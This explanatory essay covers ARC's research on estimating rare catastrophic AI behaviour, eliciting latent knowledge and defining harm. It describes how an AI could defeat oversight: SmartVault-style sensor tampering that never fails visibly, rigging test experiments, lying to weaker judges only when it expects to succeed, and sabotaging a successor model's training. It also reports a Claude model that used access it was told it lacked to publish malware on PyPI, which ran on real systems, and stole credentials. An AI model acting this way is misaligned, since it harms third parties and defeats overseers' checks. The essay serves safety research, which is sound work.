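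This is a sensible estimate if someone picked the formula at random, but it could be far too low if training selected a formula that inputs often satisfy. In that case, ARC argues, the information that made the formula special was available during training. Researchers could start with the estimate for a random network and use the same information to update it alongside training. In particular, if M sometimes deliberately causes a catastrophe, ARC hopes that some information available to the estimator would reveal this.

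By June 2026, ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm is accurate on average over possible settings of the weights, but a trained model's weights are far from typical. It also aims for a small absolute error, and an error of one in 10,000 would be excellent for many purposes but would hide a signal of one in a billion.

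Structure can also be impossible to read from a trained model's weights. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights hid its algorithm this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. ARC has not yet fully understood any non-trivial example of finding structure and giving it to an estimator, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

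Matolcsi doubts that the task is possible. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and trying to estimate the chance that it writes at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. So many unlikely routes lead to that ending that he can't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. ARC's executive director is more hopeful, but gives only about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. These goals include answering questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer.

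### The SmartVault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses sensor tampering as its main example of a model that knows more than it reports. An AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond in a room full of cameras. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. The footage may look good because the diamond is still there or because someone has tampered with the cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the possibility that someone has swapped the diamond for a fake. The cameras are the detector, and they miss any theft that leaves the footage looking normal. Developers can't directly train the AI to prevent sophisticated tampering because they have no examples of it.

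ARC claims that a skilled tamperer, whether a robber or the SmartVault itself, might still get caught one time in a trillion. Developers would rely on those rare detections when training the SmartVault to minimise detectable tampering.

ARC's claim is plausible for a robber. He doesn't know exactly where each camera points or when a guard will walk past, so one attempt in a great many might leave his screen visible at the edge of a picture. He can't reduce that chance to zero, however skilled he is. But the SmartVault uses predictions of what the cameras will show when it chooses its actions, so it can reject any plan with a visible flaw before trying it. If its predictions are good enough, it will never get caught.

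The Alignment Research Center's earlier post on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, describes tampering that never fails visibly. An AI might first calculate a hash of its next 50,000 planned actions, then install a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. If it makes any mistake, it stops moving and no tampering happens. Anyone watching would see an idle machine and a diamond in its usual place. The probability of detectable tampering is then zero, however often undetectable tampering succeeds.

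The same post gives a more realistic version, in which small changes early in a plan have chaotic effects that make the later steps impossible. Training against visible tampering would not affect either version. ARC said only that such cases are possible and did not estimate their probability. The cases refute the one-in-a-trillion claim as a general rule, but it could still hold for most real vaults.

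Developers could also install hidden cameras or run experiments, as the weaker model can in ARC's detector design. ARC objects that the AI could find the sensors or infer where they probably were. In an extreme case, it might fill the room with tiny machines that replace every object with a convincing copy. If someone broke an egg to test whether it was real, the machines would make the cracking sound and produce a yolk in time. An AI asked to design an experiment that reveals tampering could also propose one that itself tampers with the room, so even an untouched room would look suspicious.

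To avoid this, developers could call a room suspicious only if a short sequence of actions reveals something wrong, since tampering from scratch should take longer. ARC shows how this can fail. Suppose that after an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, it takes N steps to undo the work and reveal the problem. After 200 steps, revealing it takes only 10, so the room looks suspicious. After 3,100 steps, revealing it takes 300, which is longer than the 200 steps needed for a simple new act of tampering, so the heavily tampered room looks safer than an untouched one.

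### How well weaker judges do against stronger models

Researchers have not measured how often a weaker model recognises a catastrophic plan from a stronger one, but they have studied similar tasks in the field of scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this field as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. It measures ability with Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. At a 400-point gap, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the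 party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. These rates fall further for stronger systems.

Even the lowest rate is almost 100,000 times higher than the one-in-a-million chance of detection that ARC considers sufficient. If the failures were random, weak overseers would be more than good enough for ARC's argument. But an overseer that finds 10% of backdoors might always find one kind and always miss nine others, which a deceptive model could use.

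Researchers have also tested a version of ARC's idea of letting the weaker model question M. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in these experiments than in debates, where two models argue for opposing answers. When the judges were human, many of their errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. M could do the same when the weaker model asks about its plan. The experiments may overstate a judge's chances against a deceptive model, because the researchers decided when the consultant had to argue for a wrong answer, whereas a deceptive model could choose to lie only when it expected to succeed.

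The paper proposes a protocol in which a person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. This is close to what ARC needs, because it would guarantee some chance of detecting each false claim that the checks cover. If the checks were independent and each passed a false claim at most half the time, a false claim would pass ten of them less than one time in 1,000. However, the guarantee would not cover a plan that is dangerous for a reason that does not appear in M's answer, because there would be no claim to check.

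*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) measures how much the judge's strength matters. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters judged a 122-billion-parameter version's answers to programming problems, scored by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge. The smaller judge scored 0.692 in consultancy and about 0.83 in debate. When the larger model was also the judge, consultancy rose to 0.805 and debate hardly changed, so debate's advantage fell from 0.140 to 0.033. An opposing model therefore helps most when the judge is much weaker than the model it judges. In ARC's design, a much weaker model questions M, but without an opposing model. Developers could add a second copy of M as a critic, but if M is deceptive, the copy probably has the same harmful aims.

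Debate may also help people more than it helps models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant and as both debaters. The judges were people without expertise in the subject and AI models ranging from GPT-5.2 to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Debate led the people to correct their judgments, but not the weaker models. This is a bad sign for a detector built from a weaker model, although it seems to conflict with the results on programming problems. Perhaps a weak model can use an opponent's argument only when it can check the argument against code.

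*Returning to ARC* predicts that methods of this kind will eventually stop working. It says that even people who are optimistic about them typically expect them to fail once humans with untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but the paper says it could plausibly be before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A detector's recall on plans with such behaviour would then be zero, and extra time and further questions would not help, as they could if it had missed a plan because it didn't look closely enough.

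## Outputs whose harm arrives through a long chain of events

A catastrophe detector reads what M writes, but the harm depends on what happens after someone acts on it. The Alignment Research Center assumes a detector that can tell whether an action "will result in large-scale harm". That is a claim about the future, so the detector has to make a forecast. In effect, it flags an output y when

P(catastrophe | y, K) > t

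K is the knowledge behind the forecast, such as the project description, the scientific literature and whatever the developers know about M. Two detectors with different information can therefore label the same plan differently, even if both reason perfectly. The developers choose the threshold t.

Chance also affects the true catastrophe probability, P(H). If a plan has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in ten years, nobody can say today whether it will cause one. P(H) can still be defined as the probability that M's output leads to a catastrophe, over both the choice of input and everything that happens afterwards. The plan then adds a hundredth as much to P(H) as an equally likely output that is certain to cause a catastrophe.

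### From a weapon design to a sabotaged successor

Suppose M responds to a project description with an explicit weapon design. The chain of events is short, since someone only has to build the weapon and use it, and the output contains most of the evidence. But most people who receive such a design would never build it, so the chance of catastrophe might be only one in 1,000. A detector that required near certainty would miss even this clear case.

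Suppose M writes control software for a dam, with a concealed flaw that matters only when the water reaches a level it hasn't reached in 30 years. A detector could in principle find the flaw by analyzing the code. To forecast the harm, it would also need information about which dam will run the code, for how long, and who lives downstream.

Some advice is harmful only when many people follow it. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a model might know facts that people don't, such as that a certain chemical compound makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer. One refrigerator does no noticeable damage, so the danger of recommending the compound depends on how many manufacturers use it. If M recommends it to every engineer who asks, a detector that reads a single answer can't tell how widely the compound will be used.

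Besides direct risks such as coups, Winer's list of catastrophic failures includes an even less direct case, in which a model sabotages the training of a newer model, which may then perform a coup. M's output might be a small change to some training code, with no weapon or victim. To forecast the harm, the detector must estimate whether the change survives review, whether it gives the newer model harmful aims, whether that model's developers fail to notice, and whether the model gets an opportunity to act. If each step has a one-in-ten chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has a one-in-10,000 chance.

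That figure might be reasonable for an accidental bug but much too low for sabotage, because a capable saboteur would pick a change likely to get through every step. The same code can therefore warrant very different forecasts depending on M's aims, which may not be evident from the code.

### A package that ran on 15 real systems

A real case shows how much a label can depend on K. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5's task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

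The model found setup instructions that told the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It reasoned that the company's systems would install any package it published under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It couldn't get a phone number for free, and then failed to raise the money for one. It eventually found an email provider that let it sign up, opened the PyPI account and uploaded a malicious package.

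The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

This was not a catastrophe in ARC's sense. A reviewer who believed the prompt would have forecast no harm, thinking nothing could leave the simulation, while one who knew about the open connection would have forecast a real attack. Neither could have predicted that this company would be hit, and Anthropic notes that the model did not know the company existed. Forecasting an attack didn't require knowing the victim, because anyone who publishes malware on a public registry can expect some automated system to install it. A reviewer can sometimes easily predict the kind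 of harm without being able to predict the exact chain of events.

Early in the run, the model correctly predicted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, and called this "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections, although they were genuine. When scanners began to install the package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

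Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. A detector's judgement also depends on its understanding of the situation, so if developers give M and C the same false description of the environment, C will tend to approve M's mistakes. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its generally available models, which it left off for the test, would have blocked the behaviour. This is plausible because a program can recognise malware without predicting where it will run.

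### Many small risks below the threshold

Suppose M produces 10,000 outputs, each of which independently adds a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 10%. If the detector forecasts each output's chance exactly but flags only outputs with a chance above one in 1,000, it flags none, and P(F) is zero.

A simple bound shows how much an estimate of P(F) can establish in this situation. Flagged outputs contribute at most P(F) to the true catastrophe probability. Each unflagged output has a chance of at most t, so together the unflagged ones contribute at most t. Therefore:

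P(H) ≤ P(F) + t

With a threshold of one in 1,000, P(H) could still be as high as one in 1,000 even if the probability of a flagged output is zero. To show that P(H) is below one in a billion, developers would need a threshold below one in a billion and a detector whose forecasts were reliable at that level.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, encountered the accumulation problem in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and the run ended in a "death" if a reward exceeded a limit. Before each choice, a guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of death was above a threshold. One version, called the cheating guardrail, used the true probabilities. It prevented nearly all deaths at low enough thresholds, but at a threshold of 0.1 the agent died often. Bengio et al. point out that an agent taking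 a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die with a probability of about 93%.

Lowering the threshold produces false alarms. Suppose M gives 10 million outputs. One has a one-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 each have a one-in-100,000 chance, and a million each have a one-in-100-million chance. The rest are harmless. Each of these three groups adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe, so P(H) is about three in a billion per output.

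| Threshold | Outputs flagged | P(F) | Risk left in unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 1,001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,001,001 | 1 in 10 | None |

At the highest threshold, P(F) is about 33 times P(H), even though the detector misses two-thirds of the risk. At the lowest, it misses nothing but flags a tenth of everything M writes, or about 33 million outputs for every expected catastrophe. These false alarms are consistent with accurate forecasts, since an output with a one-in-100-million chance of disaster will almost always turn out fine. ARC wants a useful M that almost never triggers the detector, which is impossible at the lowest threshold unless M can avoid even tiny risks.

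Developers could drop the threshold and let the detector output the forecast itself, a possibility ARC has mentioned. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning catastrophes follow a one-in-a-million forecast one time in a million, their average over M's outputs is exactly P(H). In the example, the average would be three in a billion. Developers who prefer a yes-or-no label could have the detector flag each output at random with a probability equal to its forecast, which would make P(F) equal P(H).

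This removes the threshold problem but requires forecasts that are accurate for very small probabilities. If a cautious forecaster never assigns a probability below one in a million, even for a bread recipe, the average will be at least one in a million, which is over 300 times the true value here.

People are bad at such forecasts, so a detector that learns from their labels may be too. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) review evidence that people treat tiny probabilities inconsistently, sometimes ignoring them and sometimes exaggerating them. They discuss two cases from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. In both, five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, so the expected number of deaths is five. When the risk comes from driving out to buy headache medicine, hardly anyone objects, but when it comes from poisonous gas threatening a city, most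 people regard the harm as severe.

Beckers and colleagues describe such judgments with a weighting function, which replaces each probability with the weight people give it. The function is useful for modelling how people feel about a policy but would be a poor basis for estimating catastrophe risk. A labeller who gives a one-in-100,000 chance a weight of zero would record no risk from the 10,000 outputs above.

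The 10% figure also depends on the risks being independent. If all 10,000 outputs recommend the same compound, and that compound has a one in 100,000 chance of being catastrophically toxic, the chance of any catastrophe is also one in 100,000. P(F) and P(H) are averages over single outputs, so they are the same whether the risks are independent or shared.

### The difference an output makes

Even with a perfect forecaster, the forecasting rule would count catastrophes that M's output didn't cause. If there is a 1% chance of nuclear war in the next decade whatever M does, then every output, including the bread recipe, is followed by at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a threshold of one in 1,000 flags them all. The detector has to forecast only the catastrophes that M's output would cause, by comparing what would happen with the output and without it.

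Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formal definition based on such a comparison. They choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and measure how much better off the person would have been under it. If U is the person's utility, a number for how well things go for them, the harm is the expected value of

max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

Richens and colleagues illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate. But Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of the half who would have survived, so its expected harm is 0.1. They then subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility, so an agent can refuse to cause harm in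 exchange for an equal benefit.

For M, the default could be a refusal to answer. The expected harm of an output would then be the chance that a catastrophe follows it and would not have followed a refusal. This stops the detector from flagging bread recipes, but it can also stop it from flagging a weapon design. If a rival AI system would have supplied the same design the next day, the catastrophe would have happened anyway, so M's output would count as harmless, and so would the rival's by the same reasoning.

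Philosophers call this pre-emption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died without it. The paper's definition of causation allows a test that holds some actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives. Likewise, if we hold fixed that nobody used the rival's design and remove M's, there is no catastrophe.

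Richens and colleagues have a more complicated version of their definition, which traces particular causal paths and gives the same answer in such cases. Beckers and colleagues object that it does not explain how to choose the paths, so whoever builds the model can adjust the result.

Their definition also covers harms that several actions cause together. Suppose 100 manufacturers follow M's advice to use the refrigerator compound, and the ozone layer collapses if at least 80 do. One manufacturer's refusal would not have prevented the collapse, because the other 99 would have been enough. But if any 21 had refused, only 79 would have used the compound and the ozone layer would have survived. Any 21 of the decisions are therefore jointly a cause, and each manufacturer's decision belongs to at least one such group. A detector could therefore flag M's advice to each manufacturer, provided it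 had information about the advice to the others.

Beckers and colleagues also replace the default action with a default utility. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than this default, which separates harm from failing to help. For example, getting no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a normal part of the income, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Similarly, whether M harms people by not reporting a fault it detected in a dam would depend on whether the engineers were entitled to expect a warning.

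They argue that a default action gives the wrong answer when the default itself causes the harm. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a severe, very rare allergic reaction, the doctor followed the default, so the calculated harm is zero. Developers who took standard engineering practice as M's default would have the same problem, since using the refrigerator compound might itself be standard practice.

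The two groups even disagree about how much harm the treatments do. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues give Treatment 1 an expected harm of 0.16, because some of the patients who die after it would have lived with Treatment 2. They give Treatment 2 an expected harm of 0.20, because they count every death it causes, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. They also object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody would count as harming nobody.

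Reasonable people can disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength that their definition makes the disagreement explicit. They quote a harsher view from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. For catastrophes on ARC's scale, the default is probably easy to settle, since almost everyone would agree that people should stay alive. The cause is harder to establish. Beckers and colleagues expect the causal models in real disputes to have few variables, but a model of how a change in training code leads to a coup would need many.

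### Forecasting with an explicit model of the world

ARC's proposed detector is a weaker AI system whose picture of the world is implicit in its training. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write that picture down as a world model, which predicts the results of the AI's output. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on how likely the AI is to violate it.

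They distinguish requirements on the output itself from requirements on its consequences, which need a world model. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world in complicated ways, so a robust definition would need a very detailed model. (They also consider forbidding advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read its beliefs.)

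A detector of this kind fits ARC's formal setup. The composed function would be M followed by the world model and the specification. If all three are fixed programs, P(F) still has a definite value, and errors in the world model contribute to the difference between P(F) and P(H).

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide, from no explicit model, through simulators learned from data, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

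Human behaviour is even harder to predict. One proposal avoids predicting it by having the world model specify a set of things each person might do and requiring the AI's output to be safe for all of them. For an engineering assistant, though, the result would depend almost entirely on the set. If the set includes a user who turns a pesticide plant into a weapons factory, the detector must flag every pesticide plant, but if it leaves that user out, the guarantee doesn't cover the catastrophe.

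Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. For example, if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This formula gives weak guarantees for long chains of events. Suppose a plan's effects play out over five years, in daily steps, and the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong each day. The formula then guarantees only that the plan has at least a 16% chance of being safe. To guarantee a risk below one in a billion, the daily chance of error would have to be below about one in two trillion.

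They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate world model, which shows that such models are possible. This is a good reply for deliberate catastrophes, although the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI. It doesn't help with accidents like ozone depletion, which can happen without anyone foreseeing them. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them visible.

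Bengio and colleagues consider the case where developers do not know which model of the world is right. They start with many theories, each predicting how likely an action is to cause harm, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how plausible each theory is given the data so far. Their guardrail uses a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and that under them a plan's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million, one in 1,000 and one in two, respectively. The weighted average is about one in 200. One of their methods picks the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. That is the third theory, so the guardrail treats the plan as having a 50% chance of catastrophe.

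Another of their methods takes the most pessimistic forecast among the theories that pass a plausibility threshold set by a parameter α. In the example, an α of 0.05 excludes the third theory and gives a bound of one in 1,000. Lowering α to 0.005 includes that theory and raises the bound to one in two. Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability.

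This condition is very demanding for rare catastrophes. If developers want the guarantee to fail at most once in a billion times, α must be below one in a billion, and the guardrail has to take into account theories that are almost certainly false. For nearly any ambitious plan, some such theory will predict disaster. In the simulation, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost every action. A large α led to frequent deaths, because the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions, even though it overestimated the risk of most others. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

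They do not require developers to write down what counts as harm, but they need data about when harm has occurred and do not specify how to get it. For a catastrophe that takes years to arrive, the data would come too late.

The data can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a label records actual harm with the theory that it records whatever the recording process reports. While the process works correctly, both theories predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. If someone tampers with the record, the data will favour the second theory, which is the wrong one to act on. Their partial solution is to keep α small enough that the guardrail uses both theories, and to count tampering itself as a harm.

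Later work has not settled how to obtain a good world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn one as they act and build a simpler symbolic version alongside it, which a program can check against a specification. It cites evidence that researchers can measure how far such simplified models deviate from the original. The proposal is a research vision, and a deviation small enough for a robot's next few movements could be far too large for a five-year forecast.

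### Whose judgment sets the label

Definitions based on expected consequences include any catastrophe the forecaster can foresee, however indirect, so they would cover both the refrigerator compound and the sabotaged successor. This breadth is their main appeal, but the labels are only as accurate as the forecasts.

A detector that applies rules to the action itself does not need to forecast the consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that specifications are routine for narrow systems, such as a limit on how harmful molecules can be in automated medical research, and that developers can often find a simpler substitute for a vague concept like harm. A rule against tampering with another model's training would flag the sabotage whether or not a coup was likely to follow. Developers could also test such a detector now, because they can write examples of tampering without causing a catastrophe.

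Anthropic applies a standard of this kind to the PyPI case, judging that the lengths the model went to in publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its environment. But many of the steps, such as opening an email account, break no sensible rule. A detector that read them one at a time would have had little to flag before the model wrote the package. Similarly, nobody would have written a rule against the refrigerator compound before learning that it damages the ozone layer.

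Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a different approach, in which a specification could refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. The developers then don't need a formula for harm, and the group can use its judgment on borderline cases. However, someone still has to predict the outcome that the group would judge. If the group judges M's output instead, it has to make the forecast itself, and it may be no better at this than the weaker model in ARC's detector.

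The approach Winer finds most plausible is to build an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world according to the user's present preferences, and that defers to the user's future self on hard questions the present self can't answer. The future self will have seen some of the consequences, so its judgment is valuable for harms that arrive slowly.

One drawback of deferring to a later judgment is that M can influence the judge. M could get a favourable verdict by improving the world or by persuading the user that the world has improved. Winer regards telling these apart as a technical problem and calls for "decoupled feedback", in which the AI does not gain by influencing the judgment. Deferral has a further problem for the worst catastrophes, because if nobody survives, there is no later judgment. When M produces the output, the detector would have to predict what people would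 have said.

Winer acknowledges that ARC has no settled answer. He says it needs "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, "or perhaps states of the world". The function may be slow and impractical. Scoring outputs requires only M's text, but scoring states of the world also requires a way to predict which state an output will lead to.

He writes that ARC has spent very little time on this recently, and considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. He says this is partly because productive work requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the wider alignment field, and few people have both. He suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, ARC could use them to train a model to defer either to the user's future self or to the model's best guess about an idealised version of that self. ARC has not yet worked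 out how to do this, and he expects it will be years before anyone there can test it.

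## Defining a catastrophe by what the model itself knows

A rule about actions misses harms that nobody has thought to forbid, and a weaker system's forecast misses whatever that system can't foresee. Developers could instead count an output as catastrophic if M's own computation represents it as leading to a catastrophe, whether or not M reports this. In the forecasting rule P(catastrophe | y, K) > t, both the knowledge K and the forecast would then come from M.

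This would help most with deliberate harm. If M describes a dangerous vent as a pressure valve, the weaker model may be unable to recognise the danger, but M must represent the danger somewhere to disguise it. M also couldn't exploit the detector's blind spot on purpose, because M would have to know that a plan is harmful to choose it as a harmful plan the weaker model will miss. Long chains of events would also be less of a problem. If M alters some training code so that its successor will carry out a coup, the code may contain almost no sign of the coup, but M's reasons for the change include a forecast of one.

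A deceptive model won't report such forecasts, so researchers would have to read them from its internal activations.

### The problem as ARC posed it

Christiano and colleagues called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In the abstract of a talk, Christiano gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. The model outputs only a picture, but the velocities are somewhere in its computation.

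In the vault example, the predictor is the model that forecasts the footage. If it correctly forecasts normal footage after someone has tampered with the cameras, its computation must have taken the tampering into account. Developers could add a second output, the reporter, which shares that computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, so they must hope that it also answers harder questions honestly.

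Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both pass this training. The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, so the developers cannot tell from the training data which one they have. If tampering would fool a person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

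A reporter for the engineering assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers train the reporter on plans that human engineers can assess, and it learns to predict what an engineer would conclude. It will then call the disguised vent safe, even though it has access to everything M computes, because it has the same blind spots as the people who labelled its training data.

When labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the errors, over the direct translator, which answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that a person is sure are wrong, and training AI critics to point out how that person might be mistaken. They think an error rate as low as one in a billion might be achievable with enough care.

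Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would score equally well, so training might produce either. Even if training favours simpler reporters, it might not produce the honest one. Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell, while the people in this world see only cell counts over large areas and think in terms of moving objects. An honest reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, whereas one that imitates people needs only their rules for how objects behave. Imitation could therefore be simpler if the objects contain enough cells.

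They required a solution to ensure that the model never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. They had no formal definition of knowledge and judged proposed solutions by looking for clear failures. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case.

### Four senses of "the model knows"

A catastrophe estimate based on M's knowledge needs a more definite standard for what counts as knowing, because M can know a fact in one sense but not in another. One such fact might be that a refrigerator compound destroys ozone.

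| Sense | What is true of M | How researchers might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated on request | M says so if someone asks | Ask, although a deceptive model can lie |
| Used in planning | M takes the damage into account when choosing what to recommend | Read the belief from M's activations as it plans |
| Encoded but unused | M's weights contain the relevant chemistry, but M doesn't apply it to this recommendation | Find the chemistry in the weights and work out what follows |
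| Implicit in training | The training process contained the information, whether or not M can use it | Record the information during training |

The chosen sense of "know" can completely change the estimate. Suppose M recommends the compound once in 10,000 answers and never considers the ozone layer in those answers. They add one in 10,000 to the estimate if encoded knowledge counts, but nothing if only knowledge used in planning counts.

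Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria come closest to describing knowledge that M uses. Under these criteria, some feature of M's computation must reliably track the fact, and that connection must help M get a lower loss (its error score in training). The fact must also concern something real whose effects people roughly understand. The criteria are meant for clear cases, and a fact that M encodes but never uses might not meet them.

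If a definition counts knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, it must limit how far researchers may reason from that knowledge. Otherwise, a model that had learned the laws of physics would "know" about many dangers that neither it nor anyone else had ever worked out, because a long enough calculation from those laws would reveal them.

### Harms that M does not represent

Even if researchers could read M's forecasts perfectly, some catastrophes would not appear in them. If neither M nor anyone else knows that the compound damages the ozone layer, M's recommendation counts as harmless under any definition that depends on M's knowledge, even though the ozone layer thins. P(H) includes this catastrophe, but P(F) does not.

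M might also know about a harm that people have no concept for. Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to questions that people already understand. If someone picked the number 7 because of tiny machines in their neurons, the researchers would accept "randomness" as the explanation. This limit also excludes subtle manipulation. In their example, someone who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement for a particular viewer. Five years later the viewer decides to devote his time to making paperclips, and nothing looks wrong to him at any stage.

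They tentatively suggest fixing this by comparing the viewer with versions of himself who saw other advertisements. If nearly all of them think that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea, he has reason to distrust the one who disagrees. They note that this could fail if people need the unusual conditions to think clearly.

A model might avoid finding out whether its advice is dangerous. Suppose M could calculate the compound's effect on the atmosphere but recommends it without doing so. If M skips the calculation because it suspects a bad result, that suspicion is itself a forecast, and a low enough threshold t would catch it. But training might instead have given M a habit of not checking, in which case M never represents the danger, even though it could easily have discovered it. A standard based on what M could have worked out would cover this case, though it would require deciding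 how much work M should have done.

A model's beliefs can also be wrong. Claude Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation when it uploaded its malicious package, so a detector that used the model's belief at that moment would have labelled the upload harmless. Mistaken beliefs can also cause false alarms. If a model wrongly believed that a food additive was deadly, the detector would flag ordinary recipes.

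Finally, a plan might be spread over several models. One copy of M could design a valve, another choose the site, and a third write the control software, without any of them representing the combined result. If a fourth model divided up the work to hide its purpose, researchers could find a forecast of that result in the fourth model. But if the division arose by chance or through training, there might be no forecast to find, even by examining all the models together.

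The same difficulty can arise inside a single model. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model may train a small special-purpose model partway through a task, or run an algorithm in a scratch space, and that either may build up its own latent knowledge. A reporter trained on the outer model would then have to solve the elicitation problem again for each of these. The researchers expected a realistic AI to contain a messy mixture of such models and had very little idea how hard this would make the problem.

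### As informed as the model

The Alignment Research Center hopes for estimates that are as informed as M or the process that trained M. This could be enough for deliberate catastrophes, because M can't plan to act on information it doesn't have.

ARC's example of a model that misbehaves when its input satisfies all 100 clauses of a formula shows how information changes an estimate. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of about 1.6 in a million. If the estimator takes into account that setting one particular variable to "true" satisfies 20 of the clauses, the estimate rises to about 11 in a million, because half of all inputs set that variable to "true" and have only 80 clauses left to satisfy. ARC hopes the estimator can learn this kind of pattern from training.

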